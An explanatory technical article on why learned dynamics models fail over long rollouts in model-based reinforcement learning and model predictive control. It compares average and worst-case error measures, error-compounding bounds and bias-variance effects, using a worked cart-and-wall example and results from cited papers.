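# Average and Worst-Case Error in Learned Dynamics Models: Why Long Predictions Fail in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control

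## How dynamics models are trained and used

A dynamics model is a learned function or probability distribution that predicts a system's next state from its current state and the action it receives. In model-based reinforcement learning, a program learns this model from recorded experience and uses it to choose actions. Model-free methods learn good behaviour directly by trial and error, which takes a lot of experience. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, cites a robot hand whose controller needed 100 years of simulated experience to learn to handle a Rubik's cube. Using a model can reduce the amount of experience needed. The model-based method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) matched two model-free methods on a simulated running robot with 8 times less data than one needed and 125 times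 less than the other.

Standard training makes a model accurate on average over the recorded data, but a planner that chains many predictions together can fail because of a single inaccurate one.

### A cart on a track

Suppose a small motorised cart runs on a straight track with a wall at one end. Its state is a list of numbers, here its position and velocity, that is enough to determine what can happen next. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), once the state and the future inputs are known, the route the robot took to reach that state adds no further information about what happens next. Position alone would not be enough, since a cart one metre from the wall may be rolling towards it or away from it.

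The action is the push from the motor, which a controller sets perhaps ten times a second. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. After each action the cart earns a reward, a single number; if the task is to park close to the wall, the reward might be minus the distance to the parking spot. The return adds up the rewards of a run, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

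return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The goal is to find a policy with the highest expected return. The real dynamics determine how the state changes after each action. For a wheeled robot, they include the behavior of the motor, the wheels and any wall it hits. A dynamics model, also called a transition model, approximates the real dynamics with a distribution p(s′ | s, a; θ) over the next state s′, given the current state s and action a. The adjustable parameters θ might be the weights of a neural network.

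The meaning of "world model" varies. Murphy applies the term to any learned dynamics model, while Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, find that the wider literature has extended it to general-purpose simulators. Below, "world model" means a dynamics model that predicts images or a learned compressed state.

### Fitting the model

Training starts with data. An engineer runs the cart under some initial policy, perhaps random pushes, and records transitions: the state, the action and the state that followed. The training program then adjusts θ to minimise the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the N recorded outcomes:

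L(θ) = −(1/N) Σₙ log p(s′ₙ | sₙ, aₙ; θ)

Each term is smaller the more probability the model gave to what happened. For continuous quantities such as position, p is a density, which can exceed 1, so the NLL can be negative.

A common choice for p is a Gaussian, in which the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each input. For one coordinate of the state, the NLL of a single outcome is then

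(s′ − μ)² / (2σ²) + log σ + ½ log 2π

If σ is fixed at one value for all inputs, the last two terms are constants and the first is the squared error times a constant, so the θ that minimises average NLL also minimises mean squared error. Squared-error training is therefore NLL training with a Gaussian of fixed variance. Chua and colleagues warn against reading that variance as uncertainty, because a model trained this way on infinite data from a perfectly predictable machine would still add spread to its predictions.

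If σ can vary, a large error adds less to the loss where the model predicted a wide spread. For an error of 3 cm, the loss is 5.42 at σ = 1 cm and 2.52 at σ = 3 cm. But a wide spread increases the loss when the error is small. For an error of 0.1 cm, the loss is 0.92 at σ = 1 cm and 2.02 at σ = 3 cm.

A dynamics model's predictions are subject to two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness that more data cannot remove. For example, if dust on the track makes the wheels slip unpredictably, the same push from the same state leads to different outcomes. A learned σ can represent this. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. If the cart has hardly ever been near the wall, many different models fit the records equally well but predict different outcomes there. A single network's σ does not measure this kind of uncertainty. Chua and colleagues point out that the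 predicted variance takes arbitrary values on inputs unlike the training data, so a cart model trained in the middle of the track may assign a very low variance to a wrong prediction about an impact.

Success therefore depends on coverage, meaning how well the training data represent the states and actions that a policy or planner will visit. Gammelli and colleagues write that the simple recipe of collecting data, fitting a model and planning with it works only if coverage is sufficient.

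### Planning with the model and practising inside it

One prediction reaches a tenth of a second ahead, which is too short to be very useful, so programs chain predictions into a rollout. The program gives the model a starting state and an action, and the model predicts the next state. The program then feeds that predicted state back in with the next action and repeats this for a set number of steps. The result is a predicted trajectory with predicted rewards. Any error in a predicted state is fed back in with it, and errors tend to grow along the rollout.

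In model predictive control (MPC), a planner uses rollouts to choose each action as it is needed. For the cart, one cycle might go like this:

1. Measure the cart's current position and velocity.
2. Draw 500 random sequences of 20 pushes.
3. Roll each sequence out in the model and add up its predicted rewards.
4. Execute the first push of the best sequence.
5. Discard the other 19 pushes, measure again and start over.

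Drawing action sequences purely at random is called random shooting. Chua and colleagues used a refinement, the cross-entropy method, which concentrates new samples around the sequences that scored well. MPC is much older than learned neural models. According to Gammelli and colleagues, it originated in chemical process control in the 1970s, where the plant changed slowly enough for computers of the time to keep up.

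In each cycle, a new measurement replaces the model's last prediction, so small errors do not accumulate from one executed action to the next. They still accumulate within each plan, and replanning helps only while failure can still be avoided. For example, a car that starts braking too late will hit the obstacle however often its controller replans.

MPC can also choose badly with a perfect model, so a poor result does not by itself show that the model is at fault. In an example from Murphy, going down always earns a reward of 20. Going up leads to one of two states with equal probability, and in each state a different second move earns 30 while the other earns nothing. A planner that must fix both moves in advance values going up at 15, so it goes down. If it could choose the second move after seeing which state it had reached, it could go up and earn 30 every time.

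The other use of a model is to train a policy on imagined rollouts. The program picks starting states from the recorded data, runs the current policy in the model for some steps, and improves the policy using the resulting trajectories as if they were real. Sutton's 1991 Dyna-Q algorithm already mixed real and model-generated experience this way. The more recent Dreamer systems train their policies on rollouts of a compressed state. Murphy reports that the fourth version learned a world model from 2,500 hours of recorded Minecraft play and then trained policies purely in imagination. A trained policy can act immediately, while MPC has to search before every action. However, MPC can use a new reward function without retraining, as long as the model is still accurate.

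Both uses optimise against the model's predictions, and this changes which errors matter. Among 500 candidate sequences, the one with the highest predicted return may be a good plan, or the model may have overestimated its return. If the cart model wrongly predicts that a hard push near the wall ends in a gentle stop at the parking spot, the planner will pick that push because of the error. This is usually called model exploitation, and Gammelli and colleagues treat it as the natural behaviour of optimisation on an inaccurate model. It can also affect policies trained on imagined rollouts. Murphy notes that such a policy may query the model in states where nobody has collected data, and learn the wrong thing from its predictions.

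### Error at one input, and error on average

Where do a model's errors come from? The standard account splits the expected squared error into three parts. Write x for one input, a state together with an action, and y for one coordinate of the next state. Let f(x) be the true average of y at that input, and g(x) the prediction of a model trained on a randomly drawn training set. Let m(x) be the average of g(x) over all the training sets one might have drawn. Then

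expected squared error at x = bias²(x) + variance(x) + noise(x)

Here bias(x) = m(x) − f(x) is the error that remains after averaging over training sets, variance(x) is the average of (g(x) − m(x))², and noise(x) is the spread of y around f(x). The identity follows from writing y − g as (y − f) + (f − m) + (m − g), squaring, and averaging. The cross terms average to zero because m − g has mean zero by construction and the noise in the new outcome is independent of the training data, a condition required by the proof in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026). The identity is specific to squared error; classification has analogous ideas but no single three-term formula, according to *Model validation in machine learning* (2026).

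Suppose the cart's true average next position at some x is 10 cm from the wall, and five models trained on five data sets predict 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13 cm. The predictions average 11 cm, so the squared bias is 1. Their variance is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) / 5 = 2. If wheel slip adds noise with variance 0.5, the expected squared error is 1 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.5 square centimetres.

The noise term corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty, but variance corresponds only loosely to epistemic uncertainty. If none of the five data sets contains a collision, all five models may predict that the cart rolls smoothly through the wall. The variance there is then small and the bias large. The error is still epistemic, because a few recorded collisions would correct it, though more data without collisions would not.

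All of this applies to a single input x. A reported test loss is an average over many inputs, and *On Generalization and Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) makes the averaging explicit by integrating each of the three terms over x, weighted by P(x), the frequency of x in the data. If a model's squared error is 1 cm² on 999 of every 1,000 inputs and 400 cm² (a miss of 20 cm) on the one where the cart touches the wall, the average is about 1.4 cm². A model with a squared error of 1.4 cm² everywhere would have the same average but be far safer to plan with. The reported loss also doesn't separate bias from variance, since it usually comes from a single trained model.

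### Mean, maximum and tail

Other summaries of the same losses are less forgiving. Take a model A with these losses on ten test inputs:

1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 7, 30

and a model B that scores 6 on every one of them. The maximum loss is the largest entry in the list. Conditional value at risk at level α, or CVaR, is the mean of the worst share α of the losses, so it runs from the mean at α = 1 to the maximum when α is small.

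| Measure | Working for model A | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50 ÷ 10 | 5 | 6 |
| CVaR at 0.5 | (30 + 7 + 3 + 2 + 2) ÷ 5 | 8.8 | 6 |
| CVaR at 0.2 | (30 + 7) ÷ 2 | 18.5 | 6 |
| CVaR at 0.1 | 30 ÷ 1 | 30 | 6 |
| Maximum | largest entry | 30 | 6 |

Model A wins on the mean and loses on every other row. When α does not cut the list at a whole number of entries, a formula due to Rockafellar and Uryasev, which *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) restates, settles the matter:

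CVaR at α = the minimum over t of { t + (1/α) × average of max(loss − t, 0) }

At α = 0.2, the minimum is at t = 7 (among other values), and 7 + 5 × 2.3 again gives 18.5. At α = 0.15, the tail holds one and a half entries, and the formula gives (30 + 3.5) ÷ 1.5, or about 22.3. Papers define α differently. *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015), for instance, uses α for the share left out of the tail, so its CVaR at 0.8 is the CVaR at 0.2 here.

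A worst-case loss is the largest loss over a stated set of inputs. The 30 in the table is the largest loss over ten test inputs, and an eleventh input might have had a loss of 3,000.

### What "rare" can mean

Engineers often blame failures on rare inputs, but these may be either rare in the data or absent from it, and the two cases call for different remedies. If the cart touched the wall in one of 1,000 recorded transitions, a large enough test set will contain some contacts, and the maximum or a CVaR of the losses will show the bad predictions that the mean hides. If nobody ever drove the cart that far, no summary of losses on that data, however pessimistic, can include contacts, so someone has to collect new data or build in knowledge of walls.

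Model errors matter most for planning on inputs that are rare in the data but common in the planner's rollouts. The task is to park near the wall, so the planner goes there on every run, and it favors that region even more if the model's errors make outcomes there look better than they are. Suppose contact makes up one in 1,000 recorded transitions but one in five of the planner's queries. With the squared errors from before, the same model has an average error of 1.4 over the data and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 400 = 80.8 over the queries, because contact has more weight in the second average.

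A tail loss can account in advance for a shift of this size. The worst 0.5% of the recorded transitions consists of the contacts (0.1% of all transitions) and some ordinary ones (0.4%), so CVaR at 0.005 is (0.1 × 400 + 0.4 × 1) ÷ 0.5, which is also 80.8. If the data had contained no contacts, CVaR would have been 1.

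## A worked example: a cart, a wall and one failed prediction

The numbers in this example are invented. The cart rolls towards the wall at about 1 m/s, and its model predicts its velocity a tenth of a second ahead. In 1% of the recorded transitions, the cart hits the wall and bounces back at the same speed. Away from the wall, the model's typical error is 0.05 m/s. At the wall, the model predicts that the cart will keep rolling at 1 m/s, but its true velocity is −1 m/s, so the error is 2 m/s. More training does not reduce this error because the network is too smooth to represent this sudden reversal.

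### The wall in the average loss

Suppose the model outputs a standard deviation σ that matches its typical error, 0.05 away from the wall and 2 at the wall. The Gaussian formula then gives these NLLs, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms):

away from the wall: 0.5 + log 0.05 + 0.92 = −1.58

at the wall: 0.5 + log 2 + 0.92 = 2.11

The model's NLL is about 3.7 nats higher at the wall than elsewhere. Because collisions make up only 1% of the data, they raise the average by just 0.037 nats, from −1.577 to −1.540. A second model could predict collisions as well as the first predicts everything else, but have a typical error of 0.052 m/s instead of 0.05 on the other 99% of transitions. Its average NLL would be about the same, so this metric would not distinguish the two models, even though only the second can predict a bounce.

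The two models have very different mean squared errors. The first model's is 0.99 × 0.0025 + 0.01 × 4 = 0.0425, and collisions account for 94% of that. Collisions add little to the NLL because the model can output a large σ for them. That σ accurately describes the model's error, but a planner that uses only the predicted means ignores it.

If the model also output σ = 0.05 at the wall, each collision would have an NLL of about 798 nats and the average would jump to 6.4. Training would soon remove most of that loss by widening σ. NLL is therefore extremely sensitive to a confident error on a recorded example, but an unrecorded input adds no term to the sum. Deleting every collision from the data would even improve the average slightly, to −1.58.

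### Measured losses on simulated robots

Real losses can be just as uneven. Du and Chen (2026), in *World Models with Predictable Long-Horizon Marginals*, measured the NLL of individual transitions on twelve simulated control tasks. For each task, they trained a network to compress camera images into 256 numbers, froze it, fitted a model to predict those numbers at the next time step, and scored that model on up to 480,000 held-out transitions. The table gives the NLL in nats per dimension for five of the tasks.

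| Task | Median | Mean | Mean without the worst 0.1% | Maximum | Share above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −0.52 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 419 | 0.001% |
| Walker | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.07 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Pendulum | −0.74 | 2,840 | −0.74 | 300 million | 0.002% |
| Reacher | 0.85 | 11,100 | 3.0 | 142 million | 0.4% |
| Swimmer | 14 million | 27 million | 27 million | 294 million | 97% |

Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, resembles the cart. Its worst transition has a loss of 419 nats per dimension, or about 107,000 nats over all 256 dimensions, but the worst 0.1% of transitions together raise the mean by less than 0.003. On Pendulum, a similarly small share of transitions accounts for most of the mean, and the worst one adds more than 600 to it. Walker has no extreme losses, while the Swimmer model fits almost everything badly. A mean NLL can therefore barely reflect rare failures or come almost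 entirely from them, depending on how confident the model is when it fails.

These numbers support only limited conclusions, for three reasons. Du and Chen fitted one model per task, so another random seed might give a different maximum. Successive transitions in a recording resemble each other, so there are fewer independent examples than transitions. The compressed states come from a frozen network that was not trained together with the dynamics model.

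The extreme losses also depend on the fitted model, and the transitions themselves may be ordinary. On the 64 Acrobot transitions that this model predicted worst, a plain Gaussian model had a median NLL of only 0.83. Overconfidence explains much of the difference. When Du and Chen retrained the Reacher model with a lower limit on its predicted noise, the maximum loss fell from over 140 million to 193.

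We also can't tell from a large maximum NLL on recorded data which rollouts will fail. None of the plain Gaussian model's Acrobot rollouts stayed numerically finite for 100,000 steps. All the rollouts from the model with the 419-nat transition did, because Du and Chen designed it to preserve a fixed distribution of states over time. As they point out, likelihood scores a model on states from the data, while a rollout visits states the model generates.

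### The wall in a rollout

If each step independently has a 1% chance of a collision, a rollout avoids the wall for k steps with probability 0.99ᵏ. The chance that it hits the wall is therefore 10% in 10 steps, 39% in 50 and 87% in 200. The error that added 0.037 nats to the average loss appears in most long rollouts.

Whether the cart hits the wall depends on its position and speed, so collisions at different steps are not independent. A cart in the middle of the track cannot hit the wall in the next few steps, and one rolling fast towards it from a few centimetres away almost certainly will. The 1% collision rate also comes from the recorded data, and a planner may hit the wall more often. If steps were independent, a 20-step plan would include a collision 18% of the time at a rate of 1% per step, and 99% of the time at 20% per step.

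One missed bounce makes the rest of the rollout useless. The predicted cart moves forwards and the real one backwards, both at 1 m/s, so the gap between them grows by 20 cm per step even if the model makes no further mistake. After a second they are 2 m apart, and the predicted cart is beyond the wall. Ordinary errors of 0.05 m/s per step would separate them by about 25 cm over the same second, even if the errors were all in the same direction.

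### How errors grow from step to step

Ordinary errors can also ruin a rollout if the system amplifies them, and a standard bound describes how fast they can grow. In this bound, f is the real dynamics and f̂ is the model. The true state after k steps is sₖ, the predicted state under the same actions is ŝₖ, and the distance between them is e(k).

The bound uses two constants. The first, ε, is the largest error the model makes in one step from any state with any action. The second, L, is the Lipschitz constant of the real dynamics, the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states that receive the same action.

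To get from e(k) to e(k+1), add and subtract f(ŝₖ, a), the state that the real system would reach from the predicted state:

e(k+1) = ‖f̂(ŝₖ, a) − f(sₖ, a)‖

≤ ‖f̂(ŝₖ, a) − f(ŝₖ, a)‖ + ‖f(ŝₖ, a) − f(sₖ, a)‖

≤ ε + L·e(k)

The first term is the new error that the model makes at this step. The second is the old error after the real dynamics have stretched or shrunk it. Starting from e(0) = 0 and applying the inequality k times gives

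e(k) ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

With ε = 0.05, small differences in L matter enormously over a long rollout:

| L | The bound on e(k) | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | ε(1 − Lᵏ)/(1 − L), never above 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | kε | 0.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 1.1 | ε(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1) | 0.80 | 58 | 95 million |

When L is below 1, old errors shrink with each step and the total levels off. At exactly 1 the errors add up, and above 1 they grow exponentially. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, derived a version of this bound for models that predict probability distributions, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Song, Wang and Li (2026), in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, cite the bound as a reason to predict a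 block of future states in one call instead of chaining single steps.

The wall breaks the assumptions about both constants. Suppose two carts 1 cm apart are rolling towards the wall at 1 m/s, and a step ends after the first has bounced but before the second has. Their velocities now differ by 2 m/s. If a metre and a metre per second count as equal distances, the step has increased the distance between their states from 0.01 to about 2, so L is at least 200. Carts 1 mm apart would give 2,000, and an ideal bounce has no finite L. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists contact-rich manipulation among the tasks where L is normally above 1. The bound can be far above the actual error here, though, because the second cart bounces a hundredth of a second after the first, and most of the gap disappears.

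The other constant, ε, must bound the model's one-step error on every input, so an average loss can't supply it. The cart model's mean absolute error is 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 2, or about 0.07 m/s. With ε = 0.07 and L = 1, the formula would give an error of at most 0.7 after ten steps, which is false for any rollout that has just missed a bounce. The correct value is ε = 2, which gives a bound of 20. This bound is true but useless for a cart that moves at 1 m/s. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) cites a method called MACURA as a challenge to the assumption that a model is equally accurate across the state space.

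An average can support a weaker claim about probabilities. Adding and subtracting f̂(sₖ, a) instead of f(ŝₖ, a) gives the same recursion with the model's own Lipschitz constant, and the error bound ε then has to hold only at states that the real system visits. Suppose the error stays below 0.05 on 99% of those states. The chance that it reaches 0.05 at least once in k steps is at most k%. The bound with ε = 0.05 therefore holds with probability at least 90% for 10 steps and at least 50% for 50 steps, but this argument gives no guarantee for 200 steps.

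Li and colleagues measured prediction errors that levelled off in one case and grew explosively in another. They tested MoSim, a learned simulator with some built-in physics, on a simulated running robot called Cheetah. With random actions, its mean squared error rose from 0.05 after one step to 0.23 after 16 and 0.32 after 100, and was still 0.32 after 200. With actions from an expert policy, it rose from 0.28 after one step to 1.8 after 16 and 11 after 100, and by 200 steps the prediction was no longer a finite number. They trained a separate model on each kind of data, and the one-step errors already differed by a factor of five, so the expert's actions may not be the only cause of the difference in error growth.

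One-step accuracy was also a poor guide to which model would predict best over a long horizon. When Hopper, a one-legged robot, took random actions, MoSim had a one-step error of 0.01, compared with 0.37 for the model from Li and colleagues, which takes a whole action sequence and predicts only the final state. After 100 steps, both had an error of about 0.41.

Li and colleagues attribute this kind of mismatch partly to the one-step loss, which gives every transition equal weight. An error's effect on the final state depends on what the dynamics do to it afterwards, so early errors matter most if the system amplifies errors, and late ones matter most if it damps them.

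### From wrong states to wrong returns

A wrong predicted state harms planning only if it leads to a wrong estimate of the return. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, connects the two. It compares one policy in the real environment and in the model. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1 under two conditions that must hold at every state and for every policy:

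- The model's next-state probabilities differ from the true ones by at most ε_T, adding up the absolute differences over all next states. This sum, the L1 distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no overlap.
- The model's expected reward differs from the true one by at most ε_R.

The two expected returns then differ by at most

ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter under the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.99 it is 100, which is also the largest possible return. A reward error at one step affects only that step's reward, but a transition error can change all later rewards, so its term contains the square of the effective horizon.

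Suppose every state in the cart problem carries a 1% chance of a collision that the model omits. Then ε_T is 0.02, and with γ = 0.99 and correct rewards, the lemma allows an error of 99 out of a possible 100. Lobel and Parr show that this is an overestimate. The usual proof adds another percentage point of misplaced probability at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 100%.

They track the overlap between the true and predicted state distributions instead, and prove that after t steps it is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ. For the cart this is 0.99ᵗ, the same as its chance of having avoided the wall. The new bound is

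1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

and equals about 50 in the example. It cannot be improved without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr constructed a case that reaches it exactly. In the real environment a state pays a reward of 1 forever. In the model, the same state has a small chance at each step of leading to a state that pays nothing forever.

A real wall stays in one place, which makes the lemma's bound much looser. At the wall, the predicted and true distributions barely overlap, so ε_T is close to 2 however accurate the model is elsewhere. With ε_T = 2, even the improved bound allows an error of 99 out of a possible 100. Like the Lipschitz recursion, the lemma is weak because it uses the largest error over all states.

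### Is accumulation really to blame?

Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, uses a version of the lemma that does work with an average. For a known reward function,

difference in expected return ≤ V_max/(1 − γ) × average L1 error

where V_max is the largest possible return. The average runs over the states and actions that the policy visits in the real environment, so the wall counts only in proportion to how often the policy goes there.

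Jiang calls this growth linear in the horizon, whereas *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the original lemma's growth quadratic. The two descriptions are compatible because V_max, the largest possible return, equals the largest reward per step times 1/(1 − γ). The error therefore grows with the square of the horizon in absolute terms, but linearly as a share of V_max.

Linear growth is the best that one can hope for in general, according to Jiang. Almost all methods that learn from single transitions have at least this much, and when it comes to planning, popular model-free methods often have quadratic growth where model-based methods stay linear. Yet practitioners regard compounding error as a particular weakness of learned models. His explanation starts from what the theory requires to keep the average L1 error small:

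1. The training program fits a probabilistic model by maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimising average NLL.
2. The class of models it searches contains the true dynamics. With enough data, the fitted model's expected NLL then comes close to that of the true distribution. The remaining gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.
3. Pinsker's inequality turns a small KL divergence into a small total variation, which is half the L1 distance: total variation ≤ √(KL/2).
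4. The data cover the policy. If the policy visits no state and action more than C times as often as the data do, its average error is at most C times the average error on the data.

Many deep learning systems do not meet the first requirement. They output a single predicted state and minimise its distance from the true one, but a small distance does not imply a small L1 error. If the true velocity is certain to be 1.00 m/s and the model predicts exactly 1.05, the two distributions do not overlap and the L1 error is 2, the same as for a missed bounce. Jiang cites a 2017 finding by Talvitie that models trained on raw pixels easily generate images that the real system could never produce, and that errors often accumulate badly afterwards. A model with a small total-variation error would produce possible images most of the time. On this account, the main problem is that these models minimise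 the wrong kind of one-step error, not that errors accumulate.

Jiang also explains why models trained on distances sometimes work. If the expected return in the model changes smoothly with the state, nearby states have nearly equal returns, so a prediction close to the true state is good enough. A linear system with quadratic costs satisfies this condition. A cart near a wall may not, because stopping 1 cm short of the wall and crashing into it can have very different returns.

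The cart example supports part of this argument, because one large error makes the rollout fail without any gradual accumulation. But the model was trained by maximum likelihood and outputs a distribution, so the choice of loss did not cause the failure. The second requirement fails because the network is too smooth to represent a bounce. The fourth is also hard to satisfy, since C is at least 20 if collisions make up 1% of the data and 20% of what the planner visits. Jiang offers his account as one possible explanation and supports it mainly with theory, so it does not rule out other causes in any particular system.

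Even when error grows linearly, the model must be very accurate. To keep the error below 10% of the largest return at γ = 0.99, this argument requires an average L1 error of about 0.001 over the visited states, or a total variation of about 0.0005. Pinsker's inequality guarantees this if the KL divergence is at most about 0.0000005 nats. By comparison, the cart's collisions changed the average NLL by 0.037.

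### Removing the horizon factor

In a more restricted setting, even the linear factor disappears. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds*, analysed a method that learns from a fixed set of K recorded trajectories. It keeps every candidate model whose likelihood on the data is close to the best. For each policy it finds the lowest return that any of these models predicts, and it picks the policy for which this lowest return is highest. Up to a constant factor, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy falls short of a comparison policy by at most

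√(C·V·log(M/δ)/K) + C·log(M/δ)/K

Here M is the number of candidate models, V is the variance of the comparison policy's return, and C measures how well the data cover the comparison policy. The formula does not include the length of a trajectory.

The standard proof bounds the error at each of H steps separately and then adds the H equal terms, which produces the linear factor. Wang and colleagues instead use maximum likelihood to bound the sum of squared errors over all steps of all trajectories, so longer trajectories do not increase the total. They also scale rewards so that each trajectory's total reward is between 0 and 1, which stops the variance of the return from growing with trajectory length. If the environment and the comparison policy are both deterministic, V is zero and only the second, faster-shrinking term remains.

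The theorem assumes that the model class contains the true dynamics and that these follow the same rule at every step. It also requires coverage, and if the data contain no collisions, C is not finite for a policy that goes to the wall. The method plans for the worst of a set of plausible models, whereas the cart's planner uses only one fitted model. The theorem therefore shows that a long horizon need not make learning harder, but it gives no guarantee for the cart.

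### When no available model is right

In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the model class does not contain the true distribution. They considered models that generate a sequence one element at a time, such as language models, and imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's actions. They measured error by the squared Hellinger distance between the true and learned distributions over whole sequences, which is 0 when the two are identical and larger the less they overlap.

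When the model class contains the true model, minimising NLL gives an error of at most 2·log(M/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ, where M is the number of candidate models and n is the number of training sequences. This bound does not depend on the sequence length H. When the class does not contain the true model, Rohatgi and colleagues found cases in which the best available model has an error of at most ε² over the whole sequence, but the model that minimises NLL has an error of order ε²H, up to a ceiling. If the best model's error is 0.001 and the sequence has 200 steps, the fitted model's error could be around 0.2, ignoring constants. In these cases, minimising NLL selects the wrong model even with unlimited data.

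Changing the loss helps only to a degree. Plain NLL can do far worse than a factor of H, because a model incurs an enormous loss when it gives almost no probability to something that happens, and training may select a poor model to avoid that loss. Smoothing the loss brings the factor down to about H. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no method that sums a separate loss for each step can do better than order H in general. A different estimator, which compares distributions over whole sequences, keeps the factor constant, but it requires a nested minimisation and maximisation that is impractical at scale. They also show that, for one simple class of models and under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can improve on H by much.

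These theorems concern sequence models and imitation, but a dynamics model is similar. Under a fixed policy, it also generates a sequence one step at a time, and its usual training loss is a sum over steps. The comparison is less exact once a planner chooses new actions, because the resulting sequences no longer resemble the training data.

Experiments on imitation support the same conclusion. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) trained policies to copy an expert in tasks where the learner cannot observe the full state, and found that the error depended strongly on the horizon. Earlier experiments on similar tasks used a policy class that could represent the expert and found little such dependence. The paper concludes that misspecification, meaning a model class that does not contain the truth, may be a more fundamental cause than sampling error.

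Sampling error produces variance, while misspecification produces a bias that remains however much data one collects. The failure to predict the cart's bounce is a bias of this kind. With a thousand more recorded collisions, one could estimate the smooth network's error at the wall more accurately, but the network still could not predict the bounce.

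## A noisy linear system: what bias and variance explain

The bias-variance trade-off is one explanation for why rollouts fail. On this account, a simple model is too rigid to match the environment, a flexible model fits the noise in its training data, and a rollout magnifies the resulting error. A linear system is a good test case because short formulas give the model's bias and variance.

### A line through 100 points

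Suppose the cart's next velocity y is a straight-line function of its current velocity x, plus random noise of variance σ² from wheel slip. An engineer fits the line by least squares to n recorded transitions. A second set of recordings with the same inputs but fresh noise would give a slightly different line. Over many such sets, the prediction at x has variance

σ²(1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx)

where x̄ is the mean of the recorded inputs and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from x̄. The first term comes from uncertainty about the height of the line and the second from uncertainty about its slope. A slope error matters little near the middle of the data and more the further x is from it.

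If n = 100 and x is scaled so that the recorded inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, then Sxx = 100. The variance of the model's prediction, averaged over the recorded inputs, is σ²(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.02σ². At x = 5 it is σ²(0.01 + 0.25) = 0.26σ², or 13 times as much. The model has only two parameters, so a large variance far from the data does not imply that a model is too complex.

A test loss would barely show the difference because it also includes the noise in the outcome. The expected squared error is 1.02σ² on average and 1.26σ² at x = 5. In a rollout, however, the slope error is the same at every step, while the noise is new each time and partly cancels out.

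The usual remedy for variance is regularisation, which penalises large parameters and so shrinks the slope. If the engineer multiplies the fitted slope by a factor c between 0 and 1, the two error terms at x become

variance = σ²(0.01 + 0.01c²x²)

squared bias = (1 − c)²b²x²

where b is the true slope. Shrinking reduces the variance but adds a bias that also grows with x. The table gives the sum of the two terms in units of σ², leaving out the noise.

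| True slope b | Factor c | Average over the data | At x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| any | 1 | 0.020 | 0.26 |
| 0.2σ | 0.8 | 0.018 | 0.21 |
| σ | 0.8 | 0.056 | 1.17 |

Shrinking by a fifth reduces the error slightly everywhere when the slope is weak, but more than quadruples the error at x = 5 when the slope is strong. The best factor is c = b²/(b² + σ²/Sxx), which is 0.8 for the weak slope and 0.99 for the strong one. This factor is the same for every x except the mean, so the engineer can tune it on ordinary data. Even with the best factor, the weak-slope model's error at x = 5 is about 12 times its average error.

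### Rolling the line forward

In a rollout, each prediction from the fitted line becomes its next input. In the simplest case, a system with one state variable, sₖ₊₁ = θsₖ + noise, a model with the learned estimate θ̂ predicts k steps ahead by multiplying the starting state by θ̂ᵏ. If θ̂ is wrong by a small amount δ, then θ̂ᵏ is wrong by about kθᵏ⁻¹δ, so the variance of θ̂ᵏ is about k²θ²⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ times the variance of θ̂.

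| θ | Variance factor at 10 steps | At 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 100 | 2,500 |
| 1.1 | 556 | 28 million |

*Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (Green, Day and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this factor to models with many parameters, using the derivatives of the composed model with respect to the one-step model's parameters.

One way to avoid the amplification is to stop chaining predictions. In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) trained a model that takes a whole sequence of actions and outputs the final state directly. They reported better value estimates and better choices of action than with a one-step model. But a direct model has to learn a separate rule for each horizon, and the estimates of these rules have their own variance.

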